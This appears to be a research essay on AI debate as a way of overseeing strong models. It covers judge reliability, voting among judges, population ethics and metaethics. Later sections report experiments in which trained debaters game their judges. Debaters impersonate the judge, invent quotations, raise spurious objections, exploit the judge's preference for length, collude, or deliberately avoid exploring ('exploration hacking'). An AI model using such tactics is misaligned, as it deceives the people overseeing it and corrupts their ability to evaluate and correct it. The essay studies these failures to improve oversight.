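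Inconsistency limits how reliable judges can be, and this limit can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Philosophers chose the gamble in the disaster question 55.5 per cent of the time, averaged across its two wordings. If one option is correct, they were right either 55.5 or 44.5 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing either way. Swapping the order of the debaters would test judges of AI debate in the same way, though judges who pass could still be consistently wrong.

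*Majoritarian Philosophy*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists four possible indicators of philosophical truth in the survey. Three are the most popular answers among all respondents, among professors at the leading departments, and among specialists in the subject. The fourth is the most "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that exceeds people's predictions of its popularity by the most. For example, many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Those who know it is Canberra expect others to make this mistake, so Canberra gets more votes than predicted. The method finds knowledge that only some people have. It is less promising for free will, where both sides already know each other's arguments.

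Correlation would be easier to measure. Jaksland suggests asking philosophers a long list of questions and counting how often each pair agrees. This would show how much a majority of philosophers adds if they are reliable, but not whether they are reliable. To test that, researchers would need questions that resemble the disputed ones and have known answers. They could test philosophers on whether arguments are valid or definitions have counterexamples, and philosophers would probably do well, but they already tend to agree on such questions.

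### An experiment with 507 people

On factual questions, researchers can measure what combining judges adds. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether AI training would improve if developers pooled several people's ratings, weighted them by confidence, or let the raters discuss them first. Carro and colleagues tested all three methods in AI debate.

Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technical topics with known answers, including quantum computers, planets around other stars and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. Participants first gave their general belief about the topic, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers who were right and wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is more likely to believe the false statement that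 the United States only ever researched them than the true one that it restricted their flights.

Participants then chose between two specific statements, gave their confidence, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and chose again. In one comparison condition, they questioned a single AI consultant instead. In another, they read a debate but answered a different question about the same topic, to see whether the effect carried over. Two other groups discussed the debate after giving their second answer. Some talked to other participants for three to ten minutes, and others exchanged messages with two AI models that argued for opposite statements.

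| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
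| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

After correction for multiple tests, the gains were statistically significant only for the two kinds of voting and for single judges who answered the question they had read a debate about. Among those single judges, 21 per cent switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 per cent switched the other way. In consultancy, slightly more people switched away from the right answer than to it.

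Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate in different parts of the experiment, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. The groups never met, and the percentages count groups, not people. With majority voting, the number of correct groups rose from 31 to 45, and with weighted voting it rose from 33 to 47. Weighting votes by confidence therefore got two more groups right than a simple majority did, which could easily be luck.

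We can't credit voting with the whole difference between 57.6 and 62.5 per cent. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent judges who are each right 57.6 per cent of the time will reach 61.3 per cent by voting, so a gain of this size is plausible. But the 57.6 per cent covers only the single judges, and the voters also included people from both discussion conditions. After the debate but before any discussion, those assigned to talk with other people were right 63.0 per cent of the time, and those assigned to talk with AI models were right 54.3 per cent of the time. Most of the voters' accuracy came from the debate, and a vote among three people could add little to it.

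The differences between groups also fit the shared-error calculation. In half of the groups, most members had started with the right general belief about the topic, and accuracy rose from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent. Where most members had started with the wrong belief, accuracy rose from 19.4 to 41.7 per cent, so these groups still voted for the false statement more often than not. Single judges with the wrong general belief reached 44.4 per cent after a debate, so groups of three in which most members shared the misconception did no better than one judge alone.

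Discussion after the debate had almost no effect on accuracy, but it made people more confident. Among those who talked, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The rise matters because confidence was otherwise a useful sign that an answer was right. Across the judges who read debates, answers given with confidence of at least 75 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent of all answers. A developer who wants to weight votes by confidence should probably collect them before the judges talk.

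The experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar facts than about arguments, because the questions required specialised knowledge but no long reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### Panels of AI judges

Because human judges are expensive, Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI models. They told each model to adopt either the right or the wrong general belief about a topic, and gave one side a majority of one in every panel. Some panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For others, they mixed models from three companies and gave each model a different personal background.

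| Panel | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Seven copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Three copies, forced to reach consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
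| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three varied judges, free to disagree | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven varied judges, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Forcing a panel to agree lowered its accuracy, and going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to the final result under any method. Discussion produced a statistically significant gain only in the varied panels of seven.

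The low scores for voting partly reflect the study's design, because when judges hold firmly to their initial beliefs, the makeup of the panel largely determines the verdict. After the debate, three-judge panels voted correctly 95 per cent of the time when most of their judges had started with the correct belief, and 12 per cent of the time when most had started with a mistaken one. The panels in each pair differed in the belief of only one judge.

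Discussion went wrong because judges gave in to the majority. In the three-copy panels that were free to disagree, 25 per cent of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 per cent of majority judges. When the panel had to reach consensus, 54 per cent of minority judges changed. Minority judges who had the right answer gave it up more often (26 per cent) than those who had a wrong answer switched to the right one (18 per cent), although the difference was not statistically significant.

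In varied panels of seven this pattern reversed. Only 11 per cent of members in a correct minority changed their minds, while 28 per cent of those in a mistaken minority did. A likely reason is that members of a varied group have more to share with each other than copies of one model do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as a way for people to share their sources of information, which gives each person more information but makes their verdicts more alike. But Carro and colleagues changed the models and their personal backgrounds together, so they can't tell which helped, and they did not test voting in varied panels. Their results bear only indirectly on a proposal that diverse juries could resist debaters who exploit judges' mistakes, because the debaters they used weren't trained to do that.

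For a debate about free will, a developer might recruit judges from different countries, religions and philosophical traditions. They would be less likely to share a blind spot, and might raise objections that similar people would miss. They might also disagree more. The verdict would then depend on how many judges came from each tradition, and no theorem determines the right proportions.

### Noise, splits and winners

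Suppose that 60 out of 100 judges decide that Dana is to blame for lying even if determinism is true. This could happen because every judge is unsure, with a 60 per cent chance of blaming her on any given day, or because 60 judges are firmly convinced that she is to blame and 40 that she isn't.

Asking the same people to judge a second debate would distinguish these possibilities. Unsure judges would repeat their earlier verdict only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while convinced judges would repeat it every time. Both groups would again split about 60 to 40, so a developer who recorded only the totals would miss the difference.

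If the judges are unsure, combining enough of their verdicts averages out random errors, such as when one judge is tired or another is swayed by whoever spoke last. The result shows which way people lean. This is progress on a philosophical question if there is separate reason to think that people lean towards the truth. Otherwise, the result is only an accurate measure of human opinion, which is worth having but doesn't answer the question about Dana.

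If the judges are convinced but disagree, combining their votes reveals a split that more votes won't remove. Finding that split can still be modest progress, especially when the debate has already cleared up ambiguities and mistakes. If nearly all the judges accept Bob's first four premises but divide over the one about blame, people who care about free will know which premise to argue about next. They also know that the disagreement persisted after a fair hearing of both sides, which a survey of philosophers can't show.

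Voting also picks a winner, whether the judges split 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. Institutions that have to act, such as courts and parliaments, may need this. But it isn't progress on the philosophical question, because the vote gives the judges no new reason to believe either answer. A developer who trains a system only on the winning side also discards how the judges split, which is the most informative part of the result. Training the system to predict the share of judges on each side would at least preserve the disagreement about Dana.

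## Whether the judge detects the right answer or determines it

Calling human judges a bottleneck assumes there is an answer they fail to reach. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers, and what we should want from a debate depends on who is right.

Population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, is a good example. Suppose we rate lives on a scale where 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding and 100 is very happy. World A contains 10 billion people at 100. World Z contains 655 trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Z has 655 times as much total welfare, but many people can't believe that it is better than A. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous, gave the name "the repugnant conclusion" to the claim that a world like Z is better.

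Alice argues that Z is better than A, and Bob argues that it isn't. Whether the judge detects the right answer or determines it depends on what makes one of them right.

| What fixes the answer | A judge's error | What disagreement between judges shows | What a successful debate delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes | Picking the wrong world, however carefully | At least one judge is wrong | The truth about A and Z |
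| What people would accept after ideal reflection | Giving a verdict that reflection would overturn | Someone hasn't reflected enough, or reflection takes people to different places | An early view of where reflection would end |
| Nothing, because there is only a choice | Misunderstanding the worlds, or choosing inconsistently | The judges want different things | An informed choice |

### An answer that does not depend on us

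Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call moral facts stance-independent if they hold regardless of anyone's moral attitudes. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes a strong version of this view, on which there are facts about what preferences one should have, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them. If such facts exist, every human being could reflect for a lifetime, agree that A is better, and still be wrong.

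The word "bottleneck" fits this view well, but it is hard to see how a judge would detect such facts. Dale and Saad discuss arguments that evolution gave us our values for reasons unrelated to their truth. They compare learning this to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. They stress that these arguments are extremely controversial.

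We have a more ordinary reason to distrust our reaction to Z. Bentham's Bulldog notes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualise it, and nobody can picture 655 trillion lives. If Alice showed that the judge's aversion to Z came from neglecting scale, the judge should give the aversion less weight.

Removing such mistakes might not be enough. Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic about AI philosophy, concedes that careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more coherent, so a person with the wrong starting points could stay wrong. A debate that exposed every contradiction in a judge's views could therefore leave the judge with views that are consistent but still wrong about Z.

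### An answer that reflection would settle

Other philosophers think that value depends on our attitudes, though not always our current ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends such a view about what is good for a person. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet would benefit from eating it because they would love the taste. On Sobel's view, pineapple is good for them because they would want it if they were better informed. The informed desire makes it good for them and isn't just evidence that it is.

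Dale and Saad describe a simple moral counterpart, in which the moral facts are whatever a certain process of reflection would settle on, starting from people's actual moral attitudes and full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong would be mistaken if that process eliminated the belief. A judge could be wrong about Z in the same way, even if human attitudes are the only source of moral facts.

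David Enoch has objected that people who hold such views have no good reason to prefer idealised attitudes to actual ones. We replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if people's attitudes make moral claims true, it is unclear why anyone should idealise those attitudes first.

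Sobel replies that the purpose is to give people an accurate understanding of what they are choosing between. To test carefully which ice cream you like best, you would clean your palate between flavours and vary their order, so that leftover toothpaste didn't spoil the first one. These precautions make sense even though only your own taste determines your favourite.

The reply only partly applies to Z. Alice could correct a judge who imagines trillions of miserable people, since everyone in Z has a life worth living. But unlike a taster, who only has to notice which flavour is nicest, a judge who understands both worlds perfectly still has to decide how much the number of people matters compared with how happy each person is.

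### Only a choice

Perhaps no facts make Z better or worse than A, and reflection wouldn't settle the matter either. Judges could still be wrong about what the worlds contain, or hold contradictory principles. After a debate had corrected those errors, a judge who preferred A and one who preferred Z would be like two people who want to spend a shared budget differently.

If there were no correct answer for judges to detect, Condorcet's jury theorem would not apply to their votes. Voting might still be a fair way to decide what to do, and Dale and Saad include referendums and elected delegations among the ways people could select values for AI systems. Developers would then have to ask who is entitled to vote. The judges' accuracy would matter only on questions of fact and logic. On other questions, the human judge would not be a bottleneck, since a better judge would have no correct answer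 to reach.

### Expensive answers and missing ones

In May 2025, Dai raised the subject in the comments on the post introducing Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Dai worried that unfamiliar questions would force judges into slow philosophical reasoning, and that human philosophy is path-dependent.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the post, was more hopeful. He compared our moral and philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, whose limits were visible long before relativity or quantum theory replaced it. Even if AI systems discover a better theory that people can't follow, debaters might convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where the old theory is reliable, and the judge could then decline to answer. For example, adding up welfare may work for choosing between policies for a fixed group of people but be a poor guide to comparing A with Z. This approach would let people rely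 on AI only for some questions, and Irving acknowledged that it would fail if competition between AI systems required perfect answers to the rest.

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Dai for another reason. Soto distinguished questions whose ground truth is "expensive to compute" from questions with no ground truth, on which we can only set our intuitions against each other and discover what we want to do. Answers that are hard to compute are a problem for debate, but Soto expected them to cause trouble sooner in technical subjects, and hoped for solutions that work in any subject.

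Soto counted ethics, decision theory and some other philosophy among the questions with no ground truth. One puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, is whether to stick to a plan you would have made before learning something, even when what you have learned makes the plan look worse. Soto thinks the answer depends on which initial beliefs to act on, and that choosing them takes a kind of moral deliberation. He sympathised with the worry that people could lose most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but called this problem "totally orthogonal" to making debate work in the technical sense.

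The distinction is useful, and both kinds of question come up in the debate about Z. Whether any ranking of populations can satisfy a given list of conditions is a mathematical question. The proof may be hard to find, but a computer could check it. If the proof shows that no ranking satisfies them all, someone still has to decide which condition to give up, and there may be no right answer. Soto is also right that researchers can make debate work for computer programs without settling how people should deliberate about ethics.

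### Why the division is hard to apply

A developer who accepts Soto's distinction still has to decide which questions have a ground truth. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody can verify whether moral facts are just facts about our idealised attitudes. Anyone who claims to know that they are must think that people can know some philosophical truths they can't check. Dale and Saad make the related point that views on which morality depends on our attitudes are naturally understood as claiming that this dependence itself holds whatever our attitudes are.

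Classifying ethics as a field without ground truth is a philosophical conclusion that the moral realists in the PhilPapers Survey would reject. If developers used debate to find out whether moral questions have answers, a human judge would have to decide that too.

Judges' behaviour might not show whether there is a right answer either. If better debaters and more time led judges to agree on Z, that would be some evidence of an answer they had all been approaching, but a shared bias could also explain the agreement. If they still disagreed, there might be no answer, or there might be one that human intuitions are too poor to detect.

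Answers that depend on reflection also fit badly into this division. If everyone would reject Z after thinking about it properly, there is a ground truth about Z, even though it is a truth about us, and finding it could take a great deal of computation. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such truths would be easier for an AI system to establish than attitude-independent ones, because what we would care about under other circumstances is verifiable. We can verify it for pineapple by giving someone a slice, but nobody can carry out an ideal reflection on Z and look at the result.

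In practice, a single question can also combine both kinds. Whether a government should encourage larger families depends on economics and on how much it matters that more people exist. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, but someone has to recognise them. If one is missed, the winning debater is still rewarded, whether or not the question had a right answer.

Treating a moral question as if it had an independent answer carries a risk if it has none, so it isn't a safe default for a developer who can't tell which view is right. Suppose a judge cares deeply about people having very good lives, and Alice persuades the judge to prefer Z. If no fact made Z better, the judge has given up something they cared about without learning anything.

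### A better judge of a different question

If human judges are the bottleneck, an obvious remedy is to train better judges or replace humans with something that judges better. If moral facts are independent of us, this is like replacing a faulty thermometer, because the new judge's verdicts concern the same facts as the old one's.

If human reflection determines the right answer, replacing the human judge could change the question being answered. Dale and Saad describe one view of this kind, on which we would have had different attitudes, and so different moral facts, if we had evolved differently. They compare this with etiquette, which would also have been different if our attitudes had been. A brilliant visitor from another culture could learn our table manners and even predict how we would revise them, but couldn't correct them by consulting the manners of their own culture.

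Suppose a developer builds a judge that never makes a logical mistake and can take every one of Z's 655 trillion inhabitants into account. The judge starts with the attitude that only total welfare matters, reflects perfectly and decides in favor of Z. It has correctly worked out where its own reflection leads, but people who start by caring about how well each life goes might reach a different conclusion.

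A system that predicts where human reflection would end avoids this problem, as long as its predictions are accurate. The model judge that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 predicts the verdicts people actually give, which may differ from the ones they would give after ideal reflection. Predictions about ideal reflection are much harder to check. Making the human judge more capable raises a similar difficulty, because a person who could really picture 655 trillion lives might have little in common with the person whose attitudes were supposed to count.

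If a question has no right answer and has to be settled by choice, a new judge takes that choice away from whoever had it before, without getting any closer to an answer.

### When the order of arguments matters

The idea that reflection determines the answer assumes that reflection leads to a single answer. The order in which someone hears ordinary evidence shouldn't matter. A judge who starts at even odds and hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4, then one with a ratio of ¼, returns to even odds, and reversing the order gives the same result.

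But suppose the judge discounts arguments against their current view, so the second argument changes the odds by a factor of only 2.

- Alice first: 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, so the judge gives her view a probability of 67 per cent.
- Bob first: 1 × ¼ × 2 = ½, so the judge gives her view a probability of 33 per cent.

If Z is better or worse regardless of what we think, this discounting is a bias that a good debate should remove. It is harder to call it a bias if reflection makes the answer right. When a principle and an intuition conflict, accepting either one gives someone some reason to distrust the other, but without an independent answer, we can't check how much distrust is correct.

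Alice's best argument for Z, which is derived from one of Parfit's, shows how this could happen. She starts with world A and changes it in two steps.

1. Raise all 10 billion people from 100 to 101, and add another 10 billion people at 41. Everyone who already existed is happier, and the new people have lives worth living, so this seems to be an improvement.
2. Make everyone equal and raise the average from 71 to 75. The population is the same size, with more welfare and no inequality, so this seems to be an improvement too.

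The result is 20 billion people at 75. If Alice repeats both steps in the same proportions, each round doubles the population and lowers welfare per person by a quarter. After 16 rounds she has 655 trillion people at 1, which is Z. If every step is an improvement, and if anything better than an improvement on A is also better than A, then Z is better than A.

A judge might hear this argument before giving Z much thought, accept both steps, and then accept the conclusion. When Bob describes how little each person in Z has, the judge would attribute their own discomfort to the difficulty of imagining large numbers.

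Suppose the same judge had heard Bob first and become convinced that Z is worse. When Alice presents her steps, the judge infers that one of them must be wrong, and decides that adding people whose lives are much less good can make a world worse even if everyone else gains. The judge concludes that Alice's first step is appealing because it considers only one round at a time.

Both versions of the judge have heard every argument, hold a consistent view, and can explain why the other went wrong. Both have reached reflective equilibrium, and more debate might not move either of them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar possibility for different people, that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian.

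Someone who thinks that reflection fixes moral facts could say that one order is right, but they would need a reason for choosing it that didn't depend on already knowing whether Z is better. They could instead count as moral facts only the conclusions a person would reach in every reasonable order. That might settle many questions, such as whether a world full of agony is worse than A, and still leave it a matter of choice whether Z is better.

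Nobody knows how often the outcome of ideal reflection would depend on the order of the arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects in philosophers' quick reactions to cases, but those effects might disappear over years of thought. Researchers could give two groups of judges the arguments about Z in opposite orders, repeat them in reverse order for each group some weeks later, and see whether the groups' views converged. Judges can't forget the arguments they have already heard, so a gap that remained after the second hearing would be hard to dismiss as a passing effect.

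The order of arguments matters more in AI debate than in private reflection because the debaters help to choose it. Training them to win would reward learning which premise to raise first. Developers could randomise who speaks first, but if the judge could settle on either of two stable views, the random order would help determine which one.

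## What happens when the debaters are far stronger than the judge

Philosophers try to persuade their readers, but they get little feedback on whether they succeeded. A philosopher may get a few referees' reports on a paper and some published replies over the next decade, from people who disagree about what was wrong with it. An AI debater in training gets a verdict after each of thousands of debates, from the same judge or from a model that imitates one. Training makes the kinds of arguments that won more common, including those that won only because the judge made a mistake. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

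*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with people ranging from randomly chosen members of the public to professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, and found that AI was already more persuasive than the experts. The AI systems were told to persuade by providing information, so judges couldn't protect themselves just by ignoring emotional appeals.

### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

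Suppose a debater's honest arguments win 70 per cent of the time, but a certain trick wins 90 per cent of the time with this judge. At first the debater uses the trick in one debate in a thousand, so it hardly affects the judge's accuracy. If each round of training makes an argument more or less common in proportion to how often it wins, then

odds of using the trick after *n* rounds = (1 / 999) × (0.9 / 0.7)ⁿ

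After 28 rounds the debater uses the trick more than half the time, and after 55 it uses almost nothing else. The judge is as good as before, but now mostly sees the kind of argument they get wrong. A judge's accuracy before the debater is trained is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy afterwards.

A debater is rewarded immediately for a trick that works on one judge in one debate. Philosophers can also exploit their readers' weaknesses, and some have probably succeeded that way, but their readers differ from one another and critics have decades to expose the tricks.

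### What an equally strong opponent can do

The hope behind debate is that the opponent will expose the trick. Suppose a trick wins only 10 per cent of the time once the opponent has exposed it, and the opponent manages this in a fraction *e* of debates. The trick then wins

0.9 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × *e* = 0.9 − 0.8*e*

of the time. This is less than the 70 per cent that honest arguments win whenever *e* is above one quarter, so the opponent doesn't have to catch every trick for training to discourage it. Nor does the judge have to be as clever as the debaters. Stronger debaters will invent subtler tricks, but an equally strong opponent will also be better at spotting them, and the judge only has to follow the explanation.

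But to expose a trick, the opponent must convince the judge that it was one. If the judge can't follow the explanation, or can't tell a true accusation from a false one, *e* stays near zero however clever the opponent is. The opponent may also find it easier to use a trick of its own than to expose one. A commenter on the post introducing Buhl and colleagues' safety case expected superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge".

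Buhl and colleagues worry that two debaters could also collude by not pointing out flaws in each other's arguments. A debater that ignores a flaw gives up a reward, so training should eventually teach it to point flaws out, but only if it sometimes tries doing so. A debater could deliberately never try, so that training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule it out.

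In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker judge, using programming and logic problems and AI models that had not trained against the judge. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had the critic's opinion to rely on.

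A debater far stronger than the judge should easily be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Enabling the judge to check the debater's claims is harder, especially in philosophy. The judge can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input, but can only think about a claim that people are not to blame for what they had no choice about.

### Training against a weaker judge

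In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems over a long period. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

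When the model had no opponent, the judge's approval rose while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

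Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, Bob, who argued that Alice's solutions were wrong and earned whatever reward she lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Her accuracy also held up as training continued, which may matter more than the higher peak because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

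The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way. But some errors, including many that philosophers make, take more than 150 words to explain.

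They also made the judge weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob responded by inventing quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, but her replies relied increasingly on bold type, capital letters and accusations.

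In one version of another test by Kenton and colleagues, Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct. In the other version, he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was, and he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The judge may therefore be a bottleneck, since a debater may know the answer and still be unable to convince the judge, much as Daly's able philosophers have failed to convince each other about the consequence argument.

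Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking grew worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had largely mastered its problems before training began, so Wells and colleagues restricted how long it could reason. Both experiments show that a system can give better answers while its critic misleads the judge. Researchers can detect this in mathematics by checking the answers, but in a debate about free will they would see only that the verdicts had changed.

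Voudouris and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, also show theoretically that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. But a debater can still exploit any error that the jurors share.

### Whether the gap or the judge matters more

A judge might be easy to hack because the debaters are so much stronger, or because the judge is not very good. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small language models on school mathematics problems against various judges, with no opposing debater.

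With one small judge, the share of solutions accepted rose from 62 to 100 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. With a larger judge, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent, and the same model's accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. Even the larger judge made surprising mistakes, such as accepting a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

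Judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to be harder to fool. The gap in ability between model and judge was a weaker predictor, but Wang had only 12 pairings, too few to distinguish the two predictors statistically. If the judge's own skill matters most, judge hacking need not keep getting worse as debaters get stronger, and training human judges would be worthwhile. But these results are weak evidence about superhuman debaters, because all but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they assessed.

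### Wei Dai's worry about philosophy under pressure

Debaters could also mislead a judge by raising questions that people aren't ready to answer well. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, an essay largely inspired by the 2018 debate proposal, Dai presents philosophy as the general way people deal with unfamiliar questions. Philosophy is very slow, and it may be hard for AI systems to learn.

Dai applied this to debate in the exchange with Irving about Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Debaters could push judges into unfamiliar situations gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. A judge who faces an entirely new kind of question might give a confused answer or need a long time to think. A debater might also find words that get past a person's usual defences, as a jailbreak does with a language model. All this could happen during training, before anyone relied on the system.

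Irving broadly agreed that this was a problem and described two ways to limit it. A debate could end with a verdict of "uncertain" when its questions differ too much from the ones people usually answer well. People could also replace some human judgments with formal ones, such as computer programs and proofs. They would check these on familiar questions before using them to settle others.

Dai thought that formalising philosophy was not viable, because people have no quick way to become confident that a formal theory is right. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of how to learn from evidence, and proposals in decision theory had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving answered that these theories had held up over time in the same way as Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a wide range of conditions.

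Dai then argued that a slow process could also be fragile. Human philosophy is path-dependent, meaning that people's conclusions depend on which ideas they met first. People are prone to accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai's examples were the split between analytic and continental philosophy and the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. Dai hoped that people could still make progress if left alone, but thought the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure".

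Training debaters to win creates this kind of pressure. A debater who could predict which order of arguments would lead a judge to accept world Z could determine the judge's conclusion without saying anything false.

### Irving's reply and what it costs

Dai also objected to the comparison with physics. We can see that our philosophical theories go wrong on some questions, but we can't say exactly where they are right. An AI system that used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question would make disastrous mistakes, especially if an adversary was looking for them.

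Irving replied that judges might recognise where a theory stops being reliable and decline to answer beyond that point, even if they could never follow the better theory that AI systems had found. Physicists, for example, know the energies and distances at which they have tested Newton's theory. Irving thought philosophy was in a similar position, with known puzzles on which older theories fail and several proposed replacements.

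Under this plan, the AI systems know the better theory, but people can't use it. Irving called this a capability cap and accepted it to avoid answers that nobody can trust, provided that competition between AI systems doesn't require perfect answers. He was not very confident in this picture but thought there was a fair chance of muddling through. Dai argued that decision theory was far more confusing than the comparison suggested.

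The comparison with physics is weakest on how to find a theory's limits. Physicists agreed on how to measure energy and distance before they had relativity or quantum theory, but moral theories have no such scale. Philosophers dispute whether adding up welfare still makes sense for 655 trillion people, and a judge who rules on that question may be as open to hacking as one who rules on Z.

Still, Irving's judge needs to know less than a judge who has to choose the right theory. Someone can see that two attractive principles conflict over Z and conclude that at least one doesn't apply to Z, without knowing which. A debate that ended there would leave the question about Z unanswered, even if the debaters knew the answer.

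### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving gives a more exact method for handling a fallible judge. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

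This protects against errors that nobody has identified. Suppose Alice's claim is false and she could win only because the judge gets certain questions wrong. Those questions make up at most a fraction ε of the total, so Bob can choose those, correct the answers and win. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

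Suppose there are 10,000 questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. Alice claims that most of 1,000 trials found a drug effective, and the judge assesses each trial separately. If the judge finds 700 favourable trials, Bob can reduce the number to 600, and Alice still wins. But if the judge finds only 550, Bob can reduce the number to 450, and Alice loses even if the judge was right about every trial.

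Philosophical arguments rarely have that much redundancy. If Alice used the five-premise argument that Dana is not to blame, Bob would need to overrule only one answer to defeat it. If she argued that Dana is to blame because that seems obvious from the case, Bob could overrule that judgment too. Neither claim could win, so the procedure would give no answer about Dana. That is sensible if people's intuitions about blame may be wrong, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

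*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses a related rule, which lets Bob win by showing that a few mistakes could overturn Alice's conclusion. Suppose Alice says that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If she counts 50 out of 99, one mistake could change the result, so Bob can object and win. If she counts two-thirds when the supporters are not a majority, she must have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporters, as with the drug studies. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by picking one of those papers at random.

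The paper also proves that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it treats the judge as a black box, using the judge's answers but no information about how the judge reached them. To do better, researchers would have to learn more about how people go wrong. Roger Dearnaley suggested something similar in a comment on Irving's post. A theory that only counts people's errors doesn't capture that they make more when they are tired, rushed or under pressure, or that a manipulator can produce errors in a predictable direction.

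### Which questions count towards ε

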